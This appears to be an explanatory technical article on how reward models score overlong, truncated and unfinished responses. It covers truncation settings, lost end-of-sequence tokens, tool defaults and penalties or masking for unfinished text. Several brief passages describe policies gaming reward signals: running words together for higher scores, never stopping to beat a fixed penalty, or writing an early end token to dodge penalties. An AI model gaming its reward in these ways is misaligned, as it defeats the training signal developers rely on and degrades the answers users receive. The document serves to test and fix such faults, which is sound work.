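# How reward models score very long, truncated and padded responses

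## How a reward model scores a response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers as a stand-in for human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every response a model writes during training. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and a second model, the policy, learns to write responses that score highly.

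A standard reward model gives each response a single score, whether the response is a forty-word summary or a twenty-page report. As responses get longer, that score can be wrong in several ways, most of which result from how the model computes it.

### From text to a number

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and researchers also measure length in tokens. A reward model receives the prompt and response joined into one sequence, because the quality of a response depends on the prompt. It computes a hidden state for every token in the sequence, which is a list of numbers that encodes the token in its context. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, this list has 2,048 entries.

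To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and attach a scoring head, a small set of weights that turns one hidden state into one number. *CRISP* (2026), a project on rewarding culturally appropriate answers, uses the common form r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. With a toy hidden state of (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), weights of (1.0, 0.5, 0.4) and a constant of −0.3, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Some heads are a little larger, such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a method for training policies, which reduces the hidden state's 2,048 entries to 512 and then to one.

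The model under the head varies widely in size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses one with 72 billion.

### Learning from pairs

The head's weights start out random, and preference data gives them meaning. Each training example holds a prompt, the response that an annotator chose and the one the annotator rejected. The standard training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that the chosen response wins at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

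−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

| r(chosen) | r(rejected) | Probability that chosen wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

Each pair changes the weights in proportion to one minus the probability in the third column. By the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, as in the last row, have a larger effect than pairs with similar scores, although the paper describes the effect as largest for pairs with similar scores.

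The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the loss. A score of 0.65 means little on its own, so a useful test of a reward model compares scores for the same prompt. The loss also contains no definition of quality, so the model can lower it by giving higher scores for any feature that chosen responses tend to have, including length.

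### Where the model takes its score

A sequence of 500 tokens has 500 hidden states, one for each token, and the scoring head uses only one of them. The reading position is the position of the token whose hidden state the scoring head uses.

Most current reward models are decoders, the same architecture as chat models. In a decoder, each token's hidden state draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole response. This token is usually the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which marks the response as finished. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the loss applies to the output at the final token and the software discards all other outputs, both in training and in use.

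The discarded outputs can be far below the final score. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts and printed the head's output at every token of one summary. The output starts at −4.87 and, near the end, is −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token. Only the last value is used as the score. In all the examples they examined, the outputs before the EOS token were almost always negative, whichever policy or reward model they used.

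Software scores responses in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which it then has to skip to find the last token of the response. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page explains how the GPT-2 classifier in the company's widely used library of open models chooses which token to use. If the configuration names a padding token, the classifier looks for the last token that is not padding. Otherwise, it takes the last position in the row, even if that position holds padding.

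Another shortcut is to count the real tokens and subtract one, which gives the position of the last real token only when the padding comes after the text. If three padding tokens come before five real ones, the shortcut picks the second real token instead of the fifth. Sun fixed this fault in one of Hugging Face's classifiers in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*. The faulty version returned wrong numbers without raising an error.

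Encoder models such as DeBERTa, unlike decoders, can use the first token to represent the whole sequence, because their hidden states draw on the text in both directions. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_deberta* (2020) takes the hidden state at that token. The design is old but still used, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) included a DeBERTa reward model among the five it tested. Cutting off the end of a long response changes which token a decoder's score is read from, but an encoder's score is still read from the first token.

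### Scoring models, judges and step-by-step models

People also use the name "reward model" for systems without a single scoring head, such as LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare responses. It answers in words, and software extracts the grade or choice from its answer. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with trained scoring models on responses of up to 36,545 tokens. The judges either graded each response separately or picked the best of a set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, reached 73.6% accuracy when it picked and 40.8% when it graded. The paper attributes the drop to ties, because judges often give two responses the same grade and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. A scoring head rarely produces ties because its output is a decimal number.

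Judges can also fail to give a usable answer. One fine-tuned judge in the same study, Skywork-Critic, produced invalid output for 73.9% of items. Developers need a rule for such cases, and that rule becomes part of the reward. In *RLBFF* (2025), a generative model's reward comes from the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No", and the software assigns −50 when these words are missing from the twenty most likely tokens.

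A process reward model scores every step of a chain of reasoning, at a marker such as a blank line between steps. Lambert distinguishes it from an outcome reward model, which estimates at every token how likely the response is to end in a correct answer. Both produce many numbers for one response, and the choice of how to combine them can by itself make the final score depend on length. For example, if every step scores 0.95 and a team multiplies the scores, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.36.

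Unless the text names a judge or a process reward model, "reward model" below means a trained model with a scoring head.

### Three limits on length

Three different lengths matter when a reward model scores a policy's responses, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

- The generation limit is the largest number of tokens the policy may write before the software stops it.
- The scoring limit is the largest number of tokens, prompt and response together, that the software gives the reward model to read.
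- The training range is the span of lengths in the preference data from which the reward model learned.

The length limits used to train a reward model and to generate responses need not match. By default, the training tool described on Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page drops any pair in which either sequence exceeds 1,024 tokens, so a model trained with the defaults is not trained on anything longer. *OR Else* instead cuts long sequences to 512 tokens, which keeps the pair, but its label may then depend partly on text that was cut. Policies can generate much longer responses. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* allows 32,768 tokens per response, though it checks answers with fixed rules and uses no reward model.

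*RLBFF* reports training scalar reward models on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens and running the policy with a maximum of 10,240. Suppose another team copies both settings and sets a scoring limit of 8,192 tokens, and the policy writes a 10,000-token response to a 240-token prompt. The reward model then receives the prompt and the first 7,952 tokens of the response. The last 2,048 tokens, perhaps including the conclusion, have no influence on the score. The second half of the reward model's input also lies beyond the 4,096-token training limit, but the software may still return an ordinary-looking score.

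Going past the training range is less certain to do harm than going past the scoring limit. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained reward models on sequences padded to 638 tokens and tested them on news articles with summaries, padded to 2,021. Their largest model agreed with the human choice on 68.6% of the news pairs, against 68.9% for Reddit posts. The extra length was probably mostly in the articles, so this is weak evidence about long responses. Huang, He and colleagues tested the effect of training length more directly by training models on four groups of preference data sorted by length. The scoring models' accuracy on long responses barely changed with the training group, while generative judges tended to do better after training on longer text.

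### What the scores are for, and why to test them first

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This loop runs many times (a million responses in the summarisation work of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues), so it can find and amplify small errors in the score. Two of the smallest policies in that work ended training with higher rewards than the others, but a GPT-3.5 judge preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. These policies had learned to run words together without spaces.

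Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. A single inflated score can spoil the result, and a larger N makes one more likely. Developers also use reward models to label data, either to decide which of two responses a later model should learn to prefer or to filter out poor examples. Errors in this labeling stay in the dataset after developers stop using the reward model.

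These uses are a good reason to look for faults before training starts. Software engineers use fuzz testing to find failures before a program is used, by feeding it boundary, malformed or oversized inputs. For a reward model, a boundary input might be an empty response or one that exactly fills the scoring limit. A malformed input might lack its EOS token, and an oversized one might be several times longer than the limit. Ordinary fuzz testing often looks for crashes, but a reward model given a bad input will often return a plausible number instead. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand how the score should behave, for example that adding a page of irrelevant text should not raise it.

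Tests on very long, truncated and padded responses check for three failures. The reward model may not receive the end of a response that exceeds the scoring limit. It may score a response as if it were complete when the generation limit cut it off. Or it may receive a finished response in full but reward or penalize its length instead of its quality.

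## What happens when a response exceeds the scoring limit

Suppose a team sets a scoring limit of 2,048 tokens, and its policy answers a 300-token prompt with a 3,000-token response. Together the prompt and response have 3,300 tokens, 1,252 over the limit. The software that prepares the reward model's input can cut tokens from the end of the text, cut them from the start, drop the example, stop with an error, or pass everything to the model. Which of these happens usually depends on a default setting that the team may never have looked at.

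### Cutting the end

If the software cuts the end, the reward model receives the whole prompt and the first 1,748 tokens of the response. The other 1,252 tokens, 42% of the response, have no effect on the score. For a limit of L tokens, a prompt of P tokens and a response of R tokens, the software cuts P + R − L tokens if that number is positive. The model receives at most L − P tokens of the response, so the share that is cut grows as the response gets longer.

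| Response length | Tokens the model receives | Unseen tokens | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1,700 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,748 | 252 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 1,748 | 1,252 | 42% |
| 6,000 | 1,748 | 4,252 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 1,748 | 8,252 | 83% |

A long prompt can push a fairly short response over the limit. With a 1,500-token prompt, only 548 tokens remain for the response, so a 1,000-token response loses 45% of its tokens. This can easily happen in a long conversation, because every earlier message counts as part of the prompt. A team that monitors only the length of its policy's responses won't notice the truncation.

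Teams can also miscount tokens when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers. In the summarisation work of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, the longest reference summaries had 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 53 with the tokenizer for Pythia, the family of models they trained. At that ratio, a prompt and response totalling 2,000 tokens for the policy would total about 2,208 for the reward model. A team counting with the policy's tokenizer would think the text fit under the limit of 2,048, but the software would cut off about 160 tokens.

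### Cutting the start

Software that cuts from the start of the input keeps the last 2,048 tokens. In the example, this removes the whole prompt and the first 952 tokens of the response. The EOS token remains, so a decoder's score still comes from the right position. But the input no longer contains the user's request, so the reward model has no basis for scoring a fluent answer to a different question any lower.

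Cutting the start makes more sense for long conversations, where the latest messages usually matter most. In EasyDeL, a library for training models, the function that prepares batches for reward training defaults to a mode called "keep_end", which keeps the last tokens when it shortens a sequence. The documentation mentions the shortening only for causal language models, so it may not apply to every reward model.

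A more careful method is to shorten the prompt at a natural boundary and leave the response alone. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues allowed 512 tokens for each Reddit post and its headings. If a post was too long, their software removed its last paragraph and kept the title and the closing "TL;DR:" that asks for a summary. One post in the paper shrank from 519 tokens to 449. This removed 63 more tokens than necessary, but the reward model received a post that ended with a complete paragraph. The method works when the prompt causes the excess, but it can't help with a 3,000-token response and a limit of 2,048.

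### Dropping the example or stopping with an error

Dropping an overlong example is mainly an option for training data. A filter like the one in Hugging Face's reward-training tool removes both responses in a pair if either is too long, so it would remove a 400-token response that an annotator compared with a 3,000-token one. This keeps the reward model from learning from partial text, but it also removes the pairs that would have trained the model on longer responses.

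Dropping a response that a policy has just written is harder, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for it. The team has to remove the response from the batch or give it a fixed reward. In best-of-N selection, dropping overlong candidates means that a shorter one is always chosen, even if the reward model doesn't score short responses higher.

An error makes the problem visible but stops the run. verl, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, raises an error by default when a prompt exceeds the maximum prompt length, according to its *Config Explanation*. Users can increase the maximum or turn on a filter that removes overlong prompts beforehand. However, the check covers only prompts, so a 300-token prompt would probably pass even if the response that followed ran to 3,000 tokens.

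### Passing everything through

Some tools apply no limit unless the user sets one. Argilla's distilabel, a library for generating and scoring training data, has a step that runs a reward model on each response. By default, this step does not truncate responses and has no maximum length, so the reward model in the example would receive all 3,300 tokens.

Scoring the full response ensures that no text is left out, but the response may be longer than the reward model was built to handle. Some models have a fixed number of positions and fail with an error when a text exceeds it. Others return a score, which may be unreliable. *LongRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for long contexts, reports that the accuracy of strong reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, fell below 50% once the context exceeded 4,000 tokens. The paper describes these judgements as close to random.

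The result in *LongRM* is probably more about long prompts than long responses. The models had to check responses against important passages in a long context, and the paper's analysis suggests that they failed to connect the two. Scoring a 3,000-token response to a short question doesn't require this. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model can judge every text the software accepts.

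### Judging several responses in one prompt

An LLM judge that compares two responses in one prompt reaches the input limit sooner than a model that scores them separately. If both responses in the example have 3,000 tokens, the judge's input has 6,300 tokens, not counting instructions. With the same limit of 2,048, cutting the end leaves the user's prompt, the first 1,748 tokens of response A and none of response B. It also removes any instructions that come after the responses, such as the request to pick a winner. If the judge still picks one, its choice can't depend on the content of response B, or of response A if the order is swapped.

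A fairer method is to give each response an equal share of the space. Two responses then get 874 tokens each, half of what a single response would get. PairRM, a small open model for comparing responses, uses fixed shares of this kind. It comes from *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), whose ranking method encodes the prompt and both candidates together. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each candidate, or 2,048 in total. It therefore processes only 412 tokens of each 3,000-token response and omits 86% of the text. The 300-token prompt leaves 924 tokens of its share unused, but PairRM can't use them for the candidates.

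Many current judges accept far longer inputs, but the responses being compared must still share the available space. For example, a judge with a 32,768-token limit that needs 4,000 tokens to write out its reasoning has 28,468 left after a 300-token prompt. That leaves room for one response of 28,468 tokens, two of 14,234 each or four of 7,117 each. The judge could therefore compare 10,000-token responses in pairs, but not four at once.

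By default, judges in RewardBench 2, the second version of a widely used benchmark for reward models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compare four responses at once. The *RewardBench* instructions also describe an option to rate each response separately, and the code requires this for one part of the benchmark, where a prompt can have more than 20 responses. If the judge above had to compare 20 responses at once, it would have about 1,420 tokens for each.

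### Why different endings can get the same score

When software cuts the end of a response, the score has a simple mathematical property. Let T(x, y) be the text that remains after the software joins prompt x to response y and keeps the first L tokens. The score is then r(T(x, y)). If responses y₁ and y₂ have the same first L − P tokens, then

T(x, y₁) = T(x, y₂), and so r(T(x, y₁)) = r(T(x, y₂)).

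In the example, any two responses that share their first 1,748 tokens get the same score, even if one ends with a correct answer and the other with a wrong answer, an insult or a thousand repetitions of one word. This holds for any reward model, however accurate, because the model receives the same input both times.

Two responses that a policy writes independently will rarely begin with the same 1,748 tokens, so these exact ties are uncommon in ordinary use. They occur when someone edits the end of a response or when a policy writes several endings for one beginning. Testers can also create them by replacing the unseen part to check that the score stays the same.

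A more common problem is that two responses differ throughout, but the most important difference comes after the cut. For example, one solution to a maths problem might have a slightly clearer introduction than another but reach the wrong answer at token 2,500, while the other reaches the right one. The reward model scores only the introductions and early steps, so the wrong solution can score higher. Including the endings might not change the scores, since a reward model may give little weight to them.

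In reinforcement learning, the same property means that nothing the policy writes after its first 1,748 tokens can change the reward model's score. The penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies to later tokens, but the reward model provides no incentive to reach a correct conclusion or to stop.

### What cut pairs do to training

If a training tool cuts the end of both responses in a preference pair, the chosen and rejected texts may become identical. The two scores are then equal, so the loss is

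−log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693.

The loss is the same whatever the model's weights are, so training can't reduce it. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, confirms this. With d = r(chosen) − r(rejected), the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − σ(d)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)),

where ∇r is the gradient of a score with respect to the weights. The first factor is −1/2 when the scores are equal. The second is zero because both terms come from the same text, and so the whole gradient is zero. The pair takes up computing time but teaches the model nothing.

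A pair of different responses with equal scores also has a loss of 0.693, but ∇r usually differs between the two texts, so training can move the scores apart. A team therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a pair is useless or only difficult, and has to compare the tokens that remain after truncation.

The zero gradient also depends on turning off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. With dropout on, two copies of the same text can get slightly different scores. If the chosen copy scores 0.2 higher, the loss is 0.598, and if it scores 0.2 lower, the loss is 0.798. The average is 0.698, slightly above log 2. Training can lower this average by making the scores less sensitive to dropout, but the model still learns nothing about which response people prefer. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues turned dropout off when they trained their reward models,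 and Hugging Face's current tool turns it off by default.

An optional setting in the same tool adds a term to the loss that pulls scores towards zero, which can produce a gradient even without dropout. Training on an identical pair can then change the score of the shared text, but the pair still provides no information about which response was preferred.

Identical pairs also distort the metrics teams use to track training. Hugging Face's tool counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen response scores higher, so a tie counts as an error. If 5% of pairs become identical after truncation, accuracy can't exceed 95%. Those pairs also add about 0.035 to the average loss, however good the model becomes.

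Pairs that still differ after the cut can do more damage than pairs that become identical. Suppose an annotator rejects a response because its final answer is wrong, and the cut removes that answer. If the rejected response had the better beginning, training teaches the reward model to prefer the worse beginning. Counting identical pairs won't find these cases. Dropping overlong pairs avoids both problems but loses the data.

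### Losing the end-of-sequence token

Cutting the end can also remove the EOS token, where a decoder's score normally comes from. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues write that their code reads the score one place before the first padding token, or at the last token in the row if there is no padding. An overlong response fills the row, so the code reads the score at the last token left after the cut. In the example, this is token 1,748 of the response, which might be in the middle of a sentence or even a word.

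The training loss never applied to the output at the token where the software cuts a response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues printed the output at each token of a summary, which gives an idea of how much this can matter. A decoder's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so each output is also the score the summary would have received if the software had cut it there. The last column below expresses the size of each difference with the Bradley-Terry formula.

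| Last token kept | Score | Probability that the complete summary wins |
|---|---|---|
| "leave" | −4.63 | 0.995 |
| "me" | −3.93 | 0.990 |
| "alone" | −1.83 | 0.923 |
| "?" | 0.24 | 0.601 |
| EOS | 0.65 | equal |

Removing the last three tokens ("alone", the question mark and EOS) would lower the score by 4.58. This is a very large change, since scores from the paper's reward models of this size had a standard deviation of about 1.66 on the validation data. Removing only the EOS token would lower the score by 0.41.

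These differences could easily change a ranking. If one response has 1,700 tokens and another has 1,800, only the first keeps its EOS token. The reward model might then score the longer response much lower, even if the extra text improved it. If both responses exceed the limit, their scores may depend on whether the cut falls at a question mark or mid-phrase. In the printed summary, the outputs at "me" and at the question mark differ by 4.17.

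The evidence comes from a small model and a very short text, so other reward models may behave differently. Even in this paper, a missing EOS token didn't always mean a low score. The largest reward model gave 1.35 to another response without one, which ended "What do I do?", and −1.66 to the human-written reference for the same post.

Some training systems assign a fixed penalty to any response that lacks an EOS token. This penalty may not catch truncation before scoring, because the policy did finish its 3,000-token response. If the system checks the policy's original output, it will find an EOS token, even though the reward model's truncated copy lacks one.

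One fix is to cut the text one token earlier and put an EOS token in the freed position. In the example, the reward model would then receive 1,747 response tokens followed by EOS. It would compute the score at an EOS token, as in training, but the response would appear to end abruptly. The model might lower the score because the answer looks incomplete, even though the policy wrote a complete one. It would also still not see the text that was cut.

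### A truncation fault in RewardBench

The developers of RewardBench found a case of this fault while investigating another problem. As they explain in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a user had noticed that results changed with the batch size, the number of texts the software scores at once. One reward model with 7 billion parameters agreed with the labels in a preference dataset 42.9% of the time at a batch size of one, 47.6% at two and 48.0% at three. Batch size shouldn't affect a score, so the developers began to examine the models' input tokens.

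The tokenizer for a different reward model, built on Mistral 7B, truncated long sequences without restoring the EOS token at the end, even though the developers had set it to add EOS tokens. The software raised no error, but two of the five sequences the developers printed ended with ordinary tokens instead of EOS.

The developers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left of the text, and the results then varied less. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 47.9% across five batch sizes, while without the changes it was 43.1% at a batch size of one and 47.7% at five. Because the developers made both changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. With truncation off, overlong texts also go to the reward model in full, with the risks described above.

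Accuracy still varied with batch size after the changes. When the batch size increased from one to 20, a strong reward model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, and an older, weaker model's rose from 59.0% to 60.0%. The developers concluded that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. This estimate covers the general numerical noise in running such models but not the effect of truncation, which could be much larger for a dataset with many long responses.

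The developers suspected that models with a wider gap between chosen and rejected scores would be less sensitive to this noise. The average gap was 2.64 for the strong model and 0.82 for the weaker one, yet both models' accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Two models are too few to settle the question.

Noise can also cause identical inputs to get different scores. When the developers gave a DeBERTa model five copies of one text in a single batch, it returned −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. They attributed this to a fault in how the software handles batches for DeBERTa. Another model returned −1.11 all five times. A tester should therefore measure how much the score of one unchanged text varies before treating a small difference between two scores as meaningful.

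### Defaults in current tools

Default limits can change between versions of the same tool. Version 0.11.2 of Hugging Face's TRL library had no maximum length for reward training unless the user set one, but the current default is 1,024 tokens. A team that upgrades without setting its own limit may therefore have its longest training pairs filtered out. Setting the maximum length to "None", the old default, turns the filter off.

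TRL's tool for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also has a "max_length" setting, but there the setting cuts the joined prompt and response instead of dropping the pair. A team that uses both tools on one dataset with the same limit would therefore train on different examples.

The length limit that a developer recommends for a model may be separate from the limit that software enforces. Skywork trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 models, a family of open reward models, on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and recommends staying within that length. A tool with truncation off could still pass in 20,000 tokens, and a tool with a lower limit could cut a text that the model would have handled. Ai2's example command for running OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model sets no length limit, so the limit depends on the defaults of the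 installed version of the software.

The table shows what would happen to the 300-token prompt and 3,000-token response under several of these settings.

| Tool or model | Setting | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| TRL reward training, current | Maximum of 1,024 tokens | Drops the pair |
| TRL reward training, version 0.11.2 | No maximum by default | Depends on how the user prepares the data |
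| RewardBench after the developers' change | Truncation off | Model receives all 3,300 tokens |
| distilabel's reward-scoring step | Truncation off, no maximum | Model receives all 3,300 tokens |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Recommended maximum of 16,384 tokens | Fits within the recommended length |
| PairRM | 1,224 tokens for the prompt, 412 for each response | Model receives the prompt and 412 tokens of the response |

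No published study appears to report how often reward models in real use receive truncated responses. The documentation gives the limits, but the frequency also depends on the prompts and on how much each policy writes. A team can measure the frequency for its own system by adding any formatting the reward model requires, counting tokens with that model's tokenizer, and comparing the total with the scoring limit. It should repeat the count during training, because responses that all fit at the start may grow longer and exceed the limit.

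## Responses that stop before they are finished

A response can be incomplete before it reaches the reward model, unlike the overlong responses above, whose endings were written but never received. Suppose a policy needs 20,600 tokens to reach the answer to a hard maths problem, but the software stops it at its generation limit of 20,480. The reward model has a scoring limit of 32,768 tokens, so it receives everything the policy wrote, but the response has no ending.

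Software can recognise an unfinished response by its missing end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Length is a less reliable sign, because a policy can finish a response by writing EOS as its last permitted token. The check has to come before any formatting, because chat templates, which mark where each message starts and stops, often add an end marker automatically. An unfinished response may then look complete by the time it reaches the reward model.

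### Why the right score is disputed

A response cut off at 20,480 tokens may not contain a single mistake, and the policy might have given the correct answer with 120 more. A low score could therefore train the policy away from sound reasoning. But a high score would reward it for a long solution that the user can't use because it has no answer.

The choice depends partly on whether the generation limit is the same in training and in actual use. If it is, an unfinished response in training is a failure that users would also experience. However, some teams train with a low limit to save computing time and raise it later, so some responses that fail in training would succeed under the higher limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, gives the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, as 70.2% with a limit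 of 32K tokens and 72.4% with 64K. Most of the wrong answers therefore remained wrong under the higher limit.

### A fixed penalty for a missing EOS token

Early RLHF systems avoided the question by ignoring the reward model's score for unfinished responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summarisation system always sampled 48 tokens, replaced everything after the first EOS token with padding, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without one. As a formula, the reward is

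r(x, y) if y contains an EOS token, and −1 otherwise.

Their reasons for this rule are that it replaces an undefined score with a known number and encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

But the rule encourages finishing only if finished responses usually score above −1. The paper includes five summaries of one Reddit post with scores from its largest reward model, and the last column below shows how the rule would affect each one.

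| Source of the summary | Ends with EOS | Score | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with reinforcement learning | Yes | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Policy trained directly on preference pairs | No | 1.35 | −1 |
| Human-written reference | Yes | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Policy trained only on example summaries | Yes | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Base model without this training | No | −6.72 | −1 |

Under the rule, both unfinished summaries outrank two finished ones, including the human-written reference. The base model's summary repeats nearly the same sentence several times and stops partway through another. A policy whose finished summaries scored around −3 would get a higher reward by never stopping. Five summaries are too few to show how often unfinished responses outrank finished ones. A team can prevent this by setting the penalty below the scores of nearly all finished responses.

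### No credit without an answer

Teams that train models on maths and coding often replace the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. An unfinished response has no final answer, so it earns 0.

A reward of 0 is not neutral here. He and colleagues use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage,

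A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a group has two correct responses, one wrong response and one unfinished response. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfinished response gets an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong one, even if its reasoning was sound.

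### Masking

*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that penalizing unfinished responses can punish sound reasoning for its length and give the policy a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. It offers an alternative called overlong filtering, or masking, which removes these responses from the loss so that training makes them neither more nor less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, writes the mask as mᵢ = 1 if response i contains an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and 0 otherwise. It multiplies each response's contribution to the loss by mᵢ and divides the total by the number of tokens in the finished responses.

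A team can apply the mask before or after calculating the advantages, and He et al. tested both. The order changes the advantages of the finished responses, as you can see in the same group of four.

| Method | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mask after calculating advantages | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Mask before calculating advantages | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

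The difference is larger when every finished response is correct. With three correct responses and one unfinished one, masking afterwards leaves each correct response with an advantage of 0.58, because the unfinished response still lowers the group mean. The policy therefore learns to favour responses that finish. Masking beforehand leaves three equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

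### A penalty that grows near the limit

*DAPO* also describes a gradual penalty, which starts before a response reaches the limit. For a response of |y| tokens, the penalty is

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max.

*DAPO* sets L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384 tokens. Training adds this penalty to a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A response that finishes at 19,456 tokens with the right answer has a penalty of (16,384 − 19,456) / 4,096 = −0.75 and a total reward of 0.25. The example response, which stopped at 20,480 tokens, gets −1 for correctness and −1 for length, for a total of −2.

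With these settings, a correct answer scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so a short wrong answer can't outscore a long correct one. But training might still discourage the long answer. If a group has rewards of 1, 1, 0.25 and −1, the mean is 0.3125, and the correct answer with a reward of 0.25 gets an advantage of −0.08. If a wrong answer earned 0 instead of −1, a correct answer that finished exactly at the limit would get the same total as a short wrong one.

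A team that copies these settings should check how its software defines L_cache. In *DAPO* it is the width of the penalty zone, but in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* it is the length at which the penalty starts. Putting 4,096 into the textbook's formula would penalize responses longer than 4,096 tokens, and a 12,288-token response would get half the maximum penalty instead of none.

### Checking completeness before quality

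Reward systems for longer tasks sometimes check whether the response is complete before they judge its quality. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, train agents, which are language models that use tools, to act safely. A list of criteria called a rubric covers the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final response and its helpfulness. The rubric score runs from −1 to 1. The reward is

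- the rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response has no reasoning, when the agent reaches the stop condition
- −0.5, when it does not.

The software gives an unfinished attempt a reward of −0.5 and never applies the rubric to it, because a partial record is unreliable evidence of how the agent would have acted. A finished attempt can score lower than this. Its rubric score is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria that the agent meets, so it scores below −0.5 when p is under 25%. If the final response lacks reasoning, p has to exceed 55% for the attempt to score above −0.5.

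This order makes some sense for safety, since an agent that completes a harmful action may do more damage than one that runs out of tokens. In one of the systems that Loye and colleagues compare with *RUBAS*, a finished attempt gets 1 if another model classifies it as safe and −1 if not, while an unfinished one again gets −0.5. In another, unfinished attempts and finished failures both get 0. These systems also differ from *RUBAS* in other parts of their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether −0.5 is a good choice.

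The table applies each treatment to the example response and to a response that finishes correctly at 19,456 tokens.

| Treatment | Finishes correctly at 19,456 tokens | Stops at 20,480 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for a missing EOS token | Reward model's score | −1 |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 |
| *DAPO*'s correctness reward with masking | 1 | No effect on the loss if the mask comes first |
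| *DAPO*'s correctness reward with the gradual penalty | 0.25 | −2 |
| *RUBAS* | Rubric score, from −1 to 1, if its reasoning is present | −0.5 |

None of these treatments measures the quality of the unfinished text. A policy could also avoid some of the penalties by writing EOS in the middle of a solution. A correctness check would still give that response no credit, but a missing-EOS rule would pass it to the reward model as a finished answer.

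### What masking teaches the policy

The main objection to masking is that the policy never learns to finish. In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze argues that nothing teaches a policy to avoid an outcome that training ignores. But users do receive unfinished responses. Kalomaze also points out that harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so masking may remove many of the examples the policy most needs to learn from.

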